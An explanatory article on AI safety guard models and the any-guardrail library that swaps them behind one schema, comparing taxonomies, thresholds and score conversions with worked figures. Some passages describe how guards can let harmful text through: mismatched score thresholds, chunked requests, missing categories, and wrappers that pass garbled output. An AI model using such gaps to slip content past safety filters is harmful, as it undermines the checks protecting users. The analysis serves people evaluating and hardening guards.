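# Swapping guard models behind a common interface, and the disagreement it hides

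## What is a guard model, and why put several behind one interface?

A guard is a classifier that checks whether text going into or coming out of an AI system is unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and software agents place guards alongside the main language model to catch text such as requests for weapons instructions, harassment, encouragement of self-harm, and attempts to get the model to break its rules. The guard returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, often with the harm category it found, and the surrounding software then blocks the text or lets it pass. Some guards are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whose weights anyone can download and run. Others are moderation services, such as OpenAI Moderation and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which a vendor runs on its own servers and other programs can reach only through an API.

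A guard can sit before the main model, after it, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, says the two positions catch different failures. An input guard stops a bad prompt before the main model processes it. An output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, as when an image generator returns an indecent picture for a harmless prompt. Output checks make the user wait longer, because the product may have to hold back the finished text until the guard has read it, while an input check can often run alongside the main model. Some products screen only one side, and some guards can judge a prompt and its response in a single call.

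### Kinds of guard

An encoder classifier turns a text into numbers in one pass and computes a score for each of its labels, without generating any text. Encoders are small and fast, but they look only for what they were trained to find. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on the same 79,331 prompts. The three encoders among them had between 110 and 270 million parameters, which is tiny for language models. They also caught some kinds of harmful content much better than others. EthicalEye, for example, caught 92% of the profanity, more than any other guard, but only 19% of the violence.

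Generative guard models are language models trained to write a verdict where a chatbot would write an answer. The other 11 guards in that test were of this kind, with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Their verdicts come in different forms. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges at once whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard returns a structured record that names the harm categories it found. Its taxonomy, the list of harm categories that a guard is built to detect, has 23 entries, while Google's ShieldGemma has four categories.

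Some generative guards have no fixed taxonomy, or can set theirs aside, and apply a written policy that the operator supplies with each call. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so Artificial Analysis had to write a policy to test it. That policy lists nine kinds of forbidden content, an exception for harmless mentions of sensitive subjects, and six worked examples. A policy can cover any subject. The one in Mozilla.ai's tutorial *any llm as a guardrail* forbids planning activities on Mondays, and the sample inputs are requests for lunch suggestions on a Monday and on a Friday.

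The operator of such a guard writes the rule, but the underlying model still interprets it. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a 2026 conference session where 35 participants compared policy-reading judges with and without access to tools such as web search. The guard averaged 4.1 tool calls per run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.2 with GPT-5 Nano.

Moderation services may contain any of these designs, but the customer sees only what the API returns. OpenAI's service gives scores for 13 harm categories, and Azure's gives severity levels from 0 to 7 for four categories. The same model can be both downloadable and hosted. IBM publishes the weights of Granite Guardian and also runs it as a paid service.

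### Verdicts, thresholds and errors

Many guards compute a score and flag an input as unsafe if the score is above a threshold. Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage* gives a default threshold of 0.5, applied to the highest category score, and uses 0.1 as an example of a stricter setting. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so a guard that catches more harmful text this way will usually flag more harmless text too.

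Four counts describe how a guard performed on a labelled set of inputs. The table gives these counts per 1,000 prompts for two guards that Harsh and colleagues tested, calculated from the recall and precision they report.

| | Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | Llama Guard (12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 459 | 182 |
| Harmful, let through | 88 | 365 |
| Harmless, flagged | 208 | 50 |
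| Harmless, let through | 245 | 403 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags. Qwen3Guard flags 459 of 547, so its recall is 84% and its miss rate, the share it fails to flag, is 16%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags, which for Qwen3Guard is 208 of 453, or 46%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 459 of 667, or 69%. Llama Guard has a higher miss rate, 67%, and a lower false-alarm rate, 11%.

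F1 squeezes precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Qwen3Guard scores 0.76 in this test and Llama Guard 0.47. But F1 doesn't count the harmless inputs that a guard correctly lets through, so readers can't tell from these scores that Qwen3Guard flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts.

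The 46% figure needs careful interpretation. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, which raised both its recall and its false alarms. They also took all their harmless prompts from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and counted a prompt as harmless if Perspective API, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, had given it a toxicity score of 0.5 or less. Many of these prompts were borderline, with about four in five scoring above 0.3. A guard that flags many borderline texts may do much better on ordinary conversation.

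A guard's false-alarm rate depends on the texts it is tested on. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *WildGuard*, the guard's rate was 1.2% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, and 79% on OR-Bench, which is also meant to provoke false alarms.

Precision also depends on the proportion of harmful inputs in the traffic. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% are toxic. A guard with Llama Guard's miss and false-alarm rates from the table would flag about 23 harmful and 102 harmless prompts in every 1,000 of that traffic. Its precision would drop from a little over 78% to about 19%, even though the guard had not changed.

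Which error matters more depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform or a creative tool can tolerate a few misses to avoid annoying its users, while a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms. This is one reason a developer might try several guards before settling on one.

### One interface for many guards

Trying several guards used to mean writing a separate program for each one to put the text into the form it expected, run the model or call the service, and extract a verdict from the output. In 2025, Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, released an open-source Python library called any-guardrail to do this work. Its product page, *One interface for keeping AI agents safe*, attributes the difficulty to each guard having "its own prompts, labeling taxonomy, or fine-tuned model". The launch post, *Introducing any-guardrail*, adds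 that most guards prepare input, run the model and process the result in their own way, which makes it hard to find out which guard suits a given use.

The library handles those steps for each guard and presents the same few lines to the developer:

```python
guard = AnyGuardrail.create(GuardrailName.DEEPSET)
result = guard.validate(user_prompt)
if not result.valid:
    block(user_prompt)
```

The developer switches from deepset's classifier to OpenAI's service by changing `DEEPSET` to `OPENAI_MODERATION`. The other lines stay the same because every guard returns its result in one schema, a fixed set of fields where `valid` holds the verdict. Mozilla.ai writes in its *Types* reference that the format is shared "so application code can swap guardrails without changes".

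In practice, swapping guards sometimes means changing more than the name. A hosted service needs an account key, and a policy reader needs a policy. The call to Alinia, a multilingual service that Mozilla.ai presented in *Integrating Alinia into any-guardrail for Multilingual AI Security*, also takes a network address and a configuration that selects the detectors and sets their thresholds. By contrast, SusFactor, a guard from the security group 0DIN, can run on the developer's own machine or on 0DIN's servers with little change to the call. 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* explains that switching between the two changes a single argument and leaves the threshold the same.

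At launch, any-guardrail focused on open guards, and Mozilla.ai named closed services as one of its next steps. The current catalogue, *Guardrails*, has 40 entries, all of which return a `valid` field. Eight are described as hosted, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The catalogue includes guards built for Polish and Korean, and has expanded beyond safety in the usual sense to tools that check for personal data, answers unsupported by their source documents, and off-topic text.

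Commercial gateways offer much the same thing at a different point in the system. A gateway is a server through which a company routes its traffic to AI models, so an administrator can add or replace a guard there without changing the applications. TrueFoundry sells one. Writing for the company in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, Kumar (2026) says customers can swap guard providers through configuration, with "no code changes required". The software company WSO2 lists Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NeMo Guard in its gateway's documentation.

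### The case for interchangeable guards

The people who build these interfaces mostly justify them as a way to reduce the work of comparing guards. Pakzad helped turn an evaluation of 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios, in five languages, into written policies for guards in English and Farsi. The guards often scored identical policies differently in the two languages. Finding such differences takes many runs with many guards, which Pakzad considers infeasible "if every comparison requires new engineering".

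Kumar used TrueFoundry's gateway to compare three moderation services on 400 hand-written samples. OpenAI Moderation reached an F1 of 0.90 and took 192 milliseconds per check; Azure AI Content Safety reached 0.76 and took 52 milliseconds. Figures like these could help a buyer, but they come from a company that sells the gateway. The samples also had separate expected answers for each provider, so the two scores may not reflect quite the same standard.

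Developers may also want a common interface because they fear depending on one supplier. Mozilla.ai, in *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai* (2025), presents its tools as a way to avoid being tied to a single provider or approach. The closure of Perspective API shows why developers might care about this. Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service's last day would be 31 December 2026 and that it would not offer direct help with migration. The closure affects researchers as well as publishers, since many researchers had used Perspective as a measuring instrument. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the study of language and the evaluation of AI models. An application that reached Perspective through a common interface would need much smaller code changes, but its owner would still have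 to find out which scores on the replacement correspond to the old ones.

Proponents also argue that easy switching lets a company find a guard that fits its deployment. This seems right within limits, which Mozilla.ai acknowledged from the start. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, it described a common complaint that guards fail in a company's particular setting, and gave two possible reasons. The guard's taxonomy may not match the deployment, or real users' text may be unlike anything in the guard's training data. Mozilla.ai wrote that switching can help developers find the guard that works best, but that they would eventually need an easy way to train guards further for their own applications.

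Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two results as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold-setting method and testing software. The library enforces this rule when it displays benchmark results, but it sets no such condition for swapping guards.

Changing `DEEPSET` to `OPENAI_MODERATION` in the sample code changes what the program checks for. Mozilla.ai classes deepset's model as a detector of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. OpenAI's service looks for harmful content such as threats and sexual material. The example on the library's PyPI page, where Python developers download it, already blurs the two tasks by giving the deepset detector a question about how to hack into a system. After the swap, the program runs as before and still reads its answer from `valid`, so a developer could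 miss the change.

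## What does a shared schema keep, change and drop?

Each guard in any-guardrail has its own wrapper, a small program that turns the guard's output into the true or false value that an application reads as `valid`. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* divides this work into three stages: preparing the input, running the guard, and processing the result.

### One sentence through the three stages

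Microsoft's *Harm categories*, a guide to the ratings in Azure AI Content Safety, gives "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair" as an example of severity 2 for self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 7. Suppose a student types that sentence into a homework chatbot that uses Azure as its guard.

Mozilla.ai published the source code of an early Azure wrapper on a documentation page titled *Azure Content Safety*, so we can trace the student's sentence through it. The first function checks whether the input is the path of a file on the machine. If it is, the wrapper sends Azure that file as an image. Otherwise, it builds a text request and attaches any lists of banned terms the developer has chosen. The second function sends the request to Azure, which returns a severity for each of hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Suppose these are 0, 2, 0 and 0. The third function compares the highest severity,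 2, with the threshold, which is also 2 by default. Only a severity below the threshold passes, so `valid` is false and the chatbot blocks the student.

Some detail is lost before the third function runs. According to Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, an API reference, Azure returns only the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 unless the caller requests all eight levels. This wrapper uses the default, so levels 2 and 3 both come back as 2. Microsoft's example of level 3 for self-harm is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and wants advice. The chatbot would get the same number for that message as for the line about Oedipus.

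Other guards need more preparation. Llama Guard's wrapper puts the text into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard adds the operator's policy and an instruction to end the reply with `VIOLATION` or `SAFE`. Azure accepts at most 10,000 characters per request. According to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, the LiteLLM gateway splits longer texts into chunks and blocks the whole request if Azure flags any chunk. A harmful request split across two chunks might look harmless in both. Mistakes in preparation can also distort research. SafeRoute's developers, whose router chooses between a small guard and a large one, recomputed their results after an error in the input format.

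The wrappers can also take different inputs. Those for Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard accept the main model's response as a separate argument. Those for Azure and gpt-oss-safeguard take a single string, so a developer who wants to check both the prompt and the response has to join the two. According to *Lakera Guard*, the moderation service of that name can process a whole conversation, and its wrapper accepts either a list of messages or a plain string, which it sends as a single user message.

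### The fields of the result

Every wrapper returns a `GuardrailOutput` object. Mozilla.ai lists its ten fields in *Types*, and the project's README, *any-guardrail*, explains what most of them hold.

| Field | Contents | Can it be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| `valid` | The verdict; true means the text passed | No |
| `explanation` | The guard's reasoning or its full generated text | Yes |
| `score` | A risk number from about 0 to 1; higher is riskier | Yes |
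| `categories` | A list of results, one per category | Yes |
| `spans` | The positions of flagged words or passages | Yes |
| `modified_text` | An altered version of the text | Yes |
| `action` | What the vendor recommends doing, such as "block" | Yes |
| `usage` | The model's name, the time taken and token counts | Yes |
| `extra` | Details specific to one guard | Yes |
| `raw` | The guard's original response | Yes |

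Only the `valid` field has to carry information. The `categories` field is always a list but can be empty, and the other eight fields can be `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. Each entry in `categories` has a name and may also have a description, a score, a severity and a `triggered` field, which records whether the guard found that category in the text.

### How different outputs become one verdict

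Mozilla.ai documents each guard's translation separately. The table puts seven of them side by side, with their default settings.

| Guard | What the guard returns | `valid` is false if | `score` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | "safe", or "unsafe" and category codes | The output contains "unsafe" | None |
| WildGuard | Yes or no for harmful request, refusal and harmful response | The request or the response is harmful | None |
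| gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasoning, then `VIOLATION` or `SAFE` | The verdict is `VIOLATION` | None |
| Qwen3Guard | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and categories | The label is "controversial" or "unsafe" | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A severity for each of four categories | The highest severity is 2 or more, or a banned term appears | Highest severity divided by 7 |
| Lakera Guard | A flag, and a confidence level for each detector | Lakera flags the text | Highest confidence among detected threats |
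| OpenAI Moderation | A flag, and a score for each category | OpenAI flags the text, or the highest score is above 0.5 | Highest category score |

WildGuard's wrapper combines the guard's judgments of the request and the response, which an application may want to keep separate. If a user asks for something dangerous and the main model politely refuses, WildGuard can judge both the request and the response correctly, but the wrapper still sets `valid` to false because the request was harmful. Qwen3Guard's wrapper has the guard judge only the response, so a correct verdict makes `valid` true. An application would see the two guards disagree even though neither had made a mistake.

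Exchanges like this are common in test data. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. In its general subset, 800 of the 4,800 pairs combine a harmful prompt with a safe response. Even if WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were both perfect, their `valid` fields would differ on those pairs, which are one in six of the total.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, `valid` means only that the text complies with the operator's policy. *gpt-oss-safeguard* lists a single category for the result, `policy_violation`, whatever the policy covers. The rule in Mozilla.ai's tutorial forbids planning activities on Mondays. Under a rule like that, a request for bomb-making instructions could be marked `valid` because the rule doesn't cover it.

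The wrappers also handle failures differently. The one for Llama Guard searches the generated text for the word "unsafe" and, according to *Llama Guard*, sets `valid` to true if the word isn't there. An empty or garbled reply therefore passes. The wrappers for WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard block the text if they can't find a verdict, and record a parse failure in `extra`. *Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares guards with its own moderation system, in which several language models debate each case, and excludes unreadable outputs from the calculation. This is a reasonable way to compare judgment, but a working product has to decide on every message, so a guard that often produces unreadable output may do worse in use than in such a test.

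Some of the rules that determine `valid` are set outside the application. In *Lakera Guard Guardrail Usage*, the field follows Lakera's flag, which depends on settings in the customer's Lakera account. Lakera offers four sensitivity levels, from L1 ("lenient") to L4 ("paranoid"), and L4 is the default. An administrator who switches from L4 to L1 changes what `valid` means without changing the application's code. Similarly, under the rule in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, raising the threshold can't make a text valid if OpenAI has flagged it.

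### Turning levels into scores

The README describes `score` as a measure of how likely a text is to break the guard's rules. That description is wrong for Azure, because Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. Lakera defines its confidence levels by the probability that a text contains a particular threat. A mild insult detected with certainty would have high probability but low severity, while a possible bomb threat could have higher severity but only a 50% probability. Lakera's overall score is also the highest value from detectors with very different jobs, so a score of 1.0 may indicate high confidence that the text contains either an attack or a phone number.

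The missing scores in the table are also partly a choice. A generative guard assigns a probability to each word it could write next. Tasawong and colleagues used the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" to calculate confidence scores for such guards, including Llama Guard. A separate calibration test is needed to check whether these scores match how often the guard is right.

Of the four moderation services that Tasawong and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's returned continuous scores. The other three returned levels, which the researchers had to convert. They divided Azure's 0–7 levels by 7 and Google Model Armor's 0–3 levels by 3, and spaced Lakera's five verbal levels a quarter apart, from 1.00 for "confident" to 0.00 for "unlikely". Any-guardrail also divides Azure's levels by 7, but it gives Lakera's "unlikely" a score of 0.2 and keeps 0 for texts in which Lakera detects nothing. Both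 conversions are defensible. Google Cloud, for example, describes Model Armor's numbers as confidence levels, with higher numbers for greater confidence, but that order doesn't determine how far apart the levels are.

Tasawong and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their main results by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall at every possible threshold. This measure depends only on how a guard ranks the texts by risk, so any conversion that keeps the levels separate and in order gives the same result.

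The conversion starts to matter when a program applies a fixed threshold to the score. He and colleagues counted a text as harmful if Azure gave it a severity of 2 or more in any category, a threshold they chose by tuning. The line about Oedipus is harmful under this rule. In sevenths, its severity becomes

2 / 7 ≈ 0.286

and a program that flags scores above 0.5 lets it through. That program would ignore every severity below 4, since 3/7 is only 0.429.

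Any-guardrail's current Azure wrapper compares the original severity with the threshold of 2 but reports the converted score, as Mozilla.ai explains in the current version of *Azure Content Safety*. For the Oedipus line, it returns `valid=False` and `score=0.286`. An application that reads `valid` blocks the student, while one that applies a threshold of 0.5 to `score`, as it might with OpenAI's service, does not.

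This difference could affect a lot of harmful text. He and colleagues tested guards on requests with subtle or implicit risks. On the text-only part, Azure had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.40. Azure returned severities of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so their threshold of 2 was the most sensitive setting short of flagging everything. A threshold of 0.5 on the converted score would discard every flag at severity 2, so Azure's recall would stay at 0.40 or fall.

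Other software uses different thresholds. Microsoft's default text filter for models in its catalogue blocks medium severity and above, which means 4 or higher on the four-value scale, so the student's sentence would pass. LangWatch, a platform for monitoring and testing AI applications, has a default Azure threshold of 1. That works the same as a threshold of 2 while Azure returns only even numbers. But if a developer requests all eight levels, LangWatch will also flag texts at severity 1, such as Microsoft's example for violence, a sentence about lions and tigers killing one another.

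By default, any-guardrail takes the highest of the four Azure severities, but a developer can tell it to average them instead. Microsoft places detailed instructions for suicide at severity 6. If such a text gets 0 in the other three categories, its average is 1.5, which is below the threshold, so `valid` is true. The self-harm entry in `categories` would still show severity 6 and `triggered=True`.

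Combining scores from two services makes the spacing matter more. Suppose Azure gives a text severity 6, which converts to 0.857, and a Lakera detector rates a threat "unlikely". The average is 0.43 with Tasawong and colleagues' conversion and 0.53 with any-guardrail's. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would pass the text with the first conversion and block it with the second, even though each service returned the same level both times.

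The meaning of a score can even change between versions of the same library. The early Azure wrapper reported the original severity, so the Oedipus line scored 2 then and scores 0.286 now. An application that blocked scores of 2 or more would stop blocking anything after the upgrade, because the new scores never exceed 1.

### What happens to "controversial"?

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers created it. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one model became stricter and the other looser. (The report is inconsistent about which mix had which effect.) Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and the researchers marked a text as controversial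 where the two models conflicted. They later used a larger model to correct errors in the labels. The label therefore began as a record of disagreement between two guards built by the same researchers from the same data.

The wrapper has to turn this label into true or false. By default, controversial text fails, but *Qwen3Guard* documents a setting, `strict=False`, that lets it pass. The score is 0.5 in both cases. This number is a code for the label, not a 50% chance that the text is harmful. A program that blocks scores above 0.5 lets controversial text through, and one that blocks scores of 0.5 or more stops it.

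The Qwen Team measured the effect of each choice on seven sets of English prompts. These are F1 scores for the largest version of the guard, with 8 billion parameters:

| Test set | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Average of all seven sets | 0.862 | 0.863 |

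The Qwen Team attributes the opposite results on OpenAI's set and Aegis to the more permissive labelling in OpenAI's set and the stricter labelling in Aegis. Neither setting is better overall. The report gives this guard an average of 0.900, but only by taking the better setting for each test set, which an operator can't do without knowing the right answers in advance. With one setting throughout, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, another guard in the same comparison.

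In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter version, the third label helped or hurt depending on the setting. The guard scored 0.702 on OpenAI's set and 0.861 on Aegis without the label. Adding it raised the scores to 0.802 and 0.909 with the better setting for each set, but lowered them to 0.679 and 0.753 with the worse one. An operator who chose the worse setting would therefore have been better off with a two-label guard.

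The choice can matter even more outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the largest guard's F1 in English fell from 0.921 to 0.748 when controversial text was counted as safe instead of unsafe. The average across the 30 languages that the Qwen Team grouped as "others" fell from 0.839 to 0.439. A developer who tested `strict=False` only in English would badly underestimate its effect on those languages.

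Test sets have the same difficulty with borderline cases. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* could label a text as "sensitive", and about half of the prompts in its subset on culturally inappropriate content received that label. Most guards return only safe or harmful, so Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reasoned that the main model can still handle a sensitive prompt with care, while a sensitive response may already contain something risky. One of their examples is a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the Thai government. A guard that flagged this request would be scored as wrong, even though it would be expected to flag a response with the same label.

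### When "unsafe" counts as true

A developer who writes a wrapper by hand can lose the verdict completely. Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, offers software in which developers supply a guard as a function. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the function should return `True` to allow a text, `False` to block it, or an object that specifies some other outcome. If it returns anything else, the software falls back on Python's rules for treating values as true or false, and issues a warning. Python treats any non-empty string as true. A function like this one therefore never blocks anything:

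```python
def check_prompt(prompt):
    return classifier(prompt)  # "safe" or "unsafe"
```

Pydantic uses the label `'unsafe'` as its example of the problem and plans to make such return values an error in a future release. Until then, a function that returns a risk score can also give wrong results, because the software treats 0.97 as true and passes the text, but treats a score of exactly 0 as false and blocks it. A developer who connected any-guardrail to Pydantic's software could make a similar mistake by returning the whole `GuardrailOutput` object instead of its `valid` field. Python treats ordinary objects as true, so every text would pass.

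### What is left for an application that reads only `valid`?

Developers who need the details of a guard model's result can usually still get them through Mozilla.ai's shared schema. *Types* describes the category list as a "lossless, uniform home" for results that wrappers would otherwise have to fit into `explanation`. The early Azure wrapper put them there because its output had only `valid`, `explanation` and `score`. The current one keeps the severity of each category. Qwen3Guard's wrapper stores the original label in `extra`, and Lakera's stores the full response in `raw`.

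The category names change with the guard model. A result may contain `violence` from Azure, `S1` from Llama Guard, `harmful_request` from WildGuard or `policy_violation` from gpt-oss-safeguard. Code that looks for `violence` will find nothing after a switch to Llama Guard, and nothing in the schema makes this an error. Even `triggered` doesn't always indicate harm. WildGuard's wrapper uses it to mark a refusal by the main model, and Qwen3Guard's wrapper also adds an entry for refusals. The README suggests a line of code that lists every triggered category as "flagged", which would put refusals in the same list as harms.

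The translation also has to be updated as guards change. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its guardrail software list a patch that lets the software read responses from Nemotron 3.5, a newer version of NVIDIA's own guard.

`valid` is the only field that works the same way in code for every guard, but a developer who read only that field would make the homework chatbot treat a quotation from Greek tragedy, a plea for help after a friend's suicide and a bomb threat identically. With the category and severity, the chatbot could block the threat and respond to the two self-harm results by pointing the user to support. To let the quotation through and still catch the plea, it would also need all eight of Azure's severity levels, because Azure returns severity 2 for both texts by default. With WildGuard, the developer would also need to know whether the request or the response was harmful, because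 the main model can try again if only its response was harmful.

Parsing failures would also be hard to spot. If a software update left WildGuard's wrapper unable to read the guard's output, `valid` would be false for every message, and the logs would look like a sudden wave of attacks. The parse failures recorded in `extra` would show the real cause.

Some texts can be cleaned instead of simply allowed or blocked. Pydantic's software can remove a password or a card number and let the rest of the text through. According to its documentation, blocking an agent's answer because it repeats a secret key would throw away work the agent had already done. NVIDIA's software now distinguishes between allowing, blocking and transforming a text. `GuardrailOutput` can hold the cleaned version in `modified_text`, but an application that checks only `valid` won't use it.

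## Do two guards mean the same thing by "unsafe"?

A verdict of "safe" covers only the harms in a guard's taxonomy. Suppose two guards never make mistakes, but only one has a category for medical advice. They will disagree on every text whose only fault is giving medical advice, and better training can't remove that disagreement while their taxonomies differ. In the `valid` field of a common interface, it looks the same as an error by one guard.

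### What five guards look for

The table shows which harms each of the five guards covers. "No" means the guard has no category for that harm, although it may still flag such a text for another reason.

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | OpenAI Moderation | Azure | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under "unethical acts" |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
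| Violence | Violent crimes | Partly, under "dangerous content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Under "dangerous content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insults and harassment | Partly, as defamation or threats | Yes | Yes | Under "hate" | Under "unethical acts" |
| Help with non-violent crime | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specialised advice | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
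| Intellectual property | Yes | No | No | No | Copyright |
| Political topics | False information about voting | No | No | No | False information about governments, history or public figures |
| Attempts to override the main model's instructions | No | No | No | No | Yes, in prompts |

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) defines 13 hazards for the version of Meta's guard that also reads images. The template in any-guardrail's wrapper has a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, as *Llama Guard* notes. *ShieldGemma* (2024) defines six harms. Google's researchers trained the guard on all six but reported results only for the four they targeted, which exclude violence and profanity. Their test data had 895 examples of hate speech, 70 of violence and 40 of obscenity.

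An operator who replaced Llama Guard with Azure would lose the checks for specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and false voting information. Replacing Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard instead would keep some version of the last three.

### The same name for different rules

Guards that share a category name can apply different rules. OpenAI defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and gives as an example a frame from a war film that scored above 0.8 for violence. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse them. A vivid account of a battle can therefore be unsafe under OpenAI's definition but safe under Llama Guard's.

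The definitions of self-harm also differ on whether they cover a speaker's own thoughts of self-harm, which could matter more. OpenAI has a separate category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. Microsoft places wishes and fantasies about suicide at medium severity. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard define self-harm as content that encourages it or helps someone do it, and neither definition mentions a speaker's own intentions. These two guards may still flag such messages, but a support service that uses OpenAI's category to find users in crisis would need to test this before switching.

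Definitions of specialised advice differ too. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing AI applications, defines its medical category as any text about health, so it includes questions such as "Can I take Panadol and antihistamine together?" Llama Guard's category covers responses that contain medical advice, so it would flag the answer "yes, take one of each" but not the question. *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying written policies without retraining a model, includes a policy that forbids medical advice only if it lacks a disclaimer. An answer that admitted some uncertainty and recommended asking a doctor would comply.

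Qwen3Guard's category "politically sensitive topics" covers only deliberate falsehoods that could deceive the public or cause social harm, though its name suggests political discussion in general. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a test on 1,412 Chinese prompts about political topics, which the Qwen Team collected itself. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.886 with "controversial" counted as unsafe, compared with 0.198 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.130 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Neither of the other two guards has a category like Qwen's, so their low scores are weak evidence about their ability.

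That test set strongly affects the overall comparison because it is one of only three sets of Chinese prompts. With all three, Qwen3Guard averages 0.815 in this setting and Llama Guard 3 averages 0.456, a gap of 36 points. Without the political prompts, the averages are 0.780 and 0.585, and the gap falls to about 20 points.

The Qwen Team found that datasets disagreed more about prompts than about responses. It suggested this was because some developers let borderline prompts through, trusting the main model to answer safely, while others block them even if the answer might have been harmless. Two developers could therefore agree on every category of harmful answer and still train guards that disagree about prompts.

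### Therapy conversations and "specialised advice"

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how guards handle real counselling. They were concerned that a guard might stop a therapy chatbot from discussing subjects that therapists have to be able to talk about, such as suicidal thoughts. They used 258 transcripts of counselling conversations, which earlier researchers had sorted by quality. The counsellor showed empathy and focused on the client's perspective in the 154 high-quality conversations, but mostly gave directives or potentially harmful advice in the 104 low-quality ones.

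Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand using OpenAI's categories: harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They both labelled the first 25 low-quality transcripts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their criteria, they divided the remaining transcripts between them, so most of the labels reflect one person's judgment.

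The team then gave the same text to OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. They ran each guard five times on every conversation and took the majority verdict. Few results changed between runs, and the changes usually added or removed a secondary category without affecting the verdict.

OpenAI flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, while Llama Guard flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's unsafe results were in its "Specialized Advice" category. Therapists often offer suggestions and guidance, so an ordinary session can fit Meta's definition. Without that category, Llama Guard's rate would be about

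28% × 0.10 ≈ 3%

which is close to the other two. Most of the gap is therefore a difference of policy. OpenAI Moderation and ShieldGemma have no category for specialised advice, so they made no mistake under their own rules when they passed a therapist's suggestion. Llama Guard made no mistake when it flagged one. A developer who saw only the verdicts might conclude that Llama Guard was oversensitive, or that the other two were missing almost all of the harm.

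This doesn't mean that the guards were good at the task. Kim and colleagues also measured how well they detected toxic or inappropriate responses by therapists. They reported recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a guard correctly passes. Those two numbers are enough to work out the false-alarm rate:

| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate |
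|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Mistral model trained on counselling data | 51% | 35% |

Llama Guard flagged inappropriate and acceptable responses at nearly the same rate. This would make sense if it was mostly flagging advice, which good and bad therapists both give. All three general-purpose guards missed most of the inappropriate responses, and the specially trained model missed almost half.

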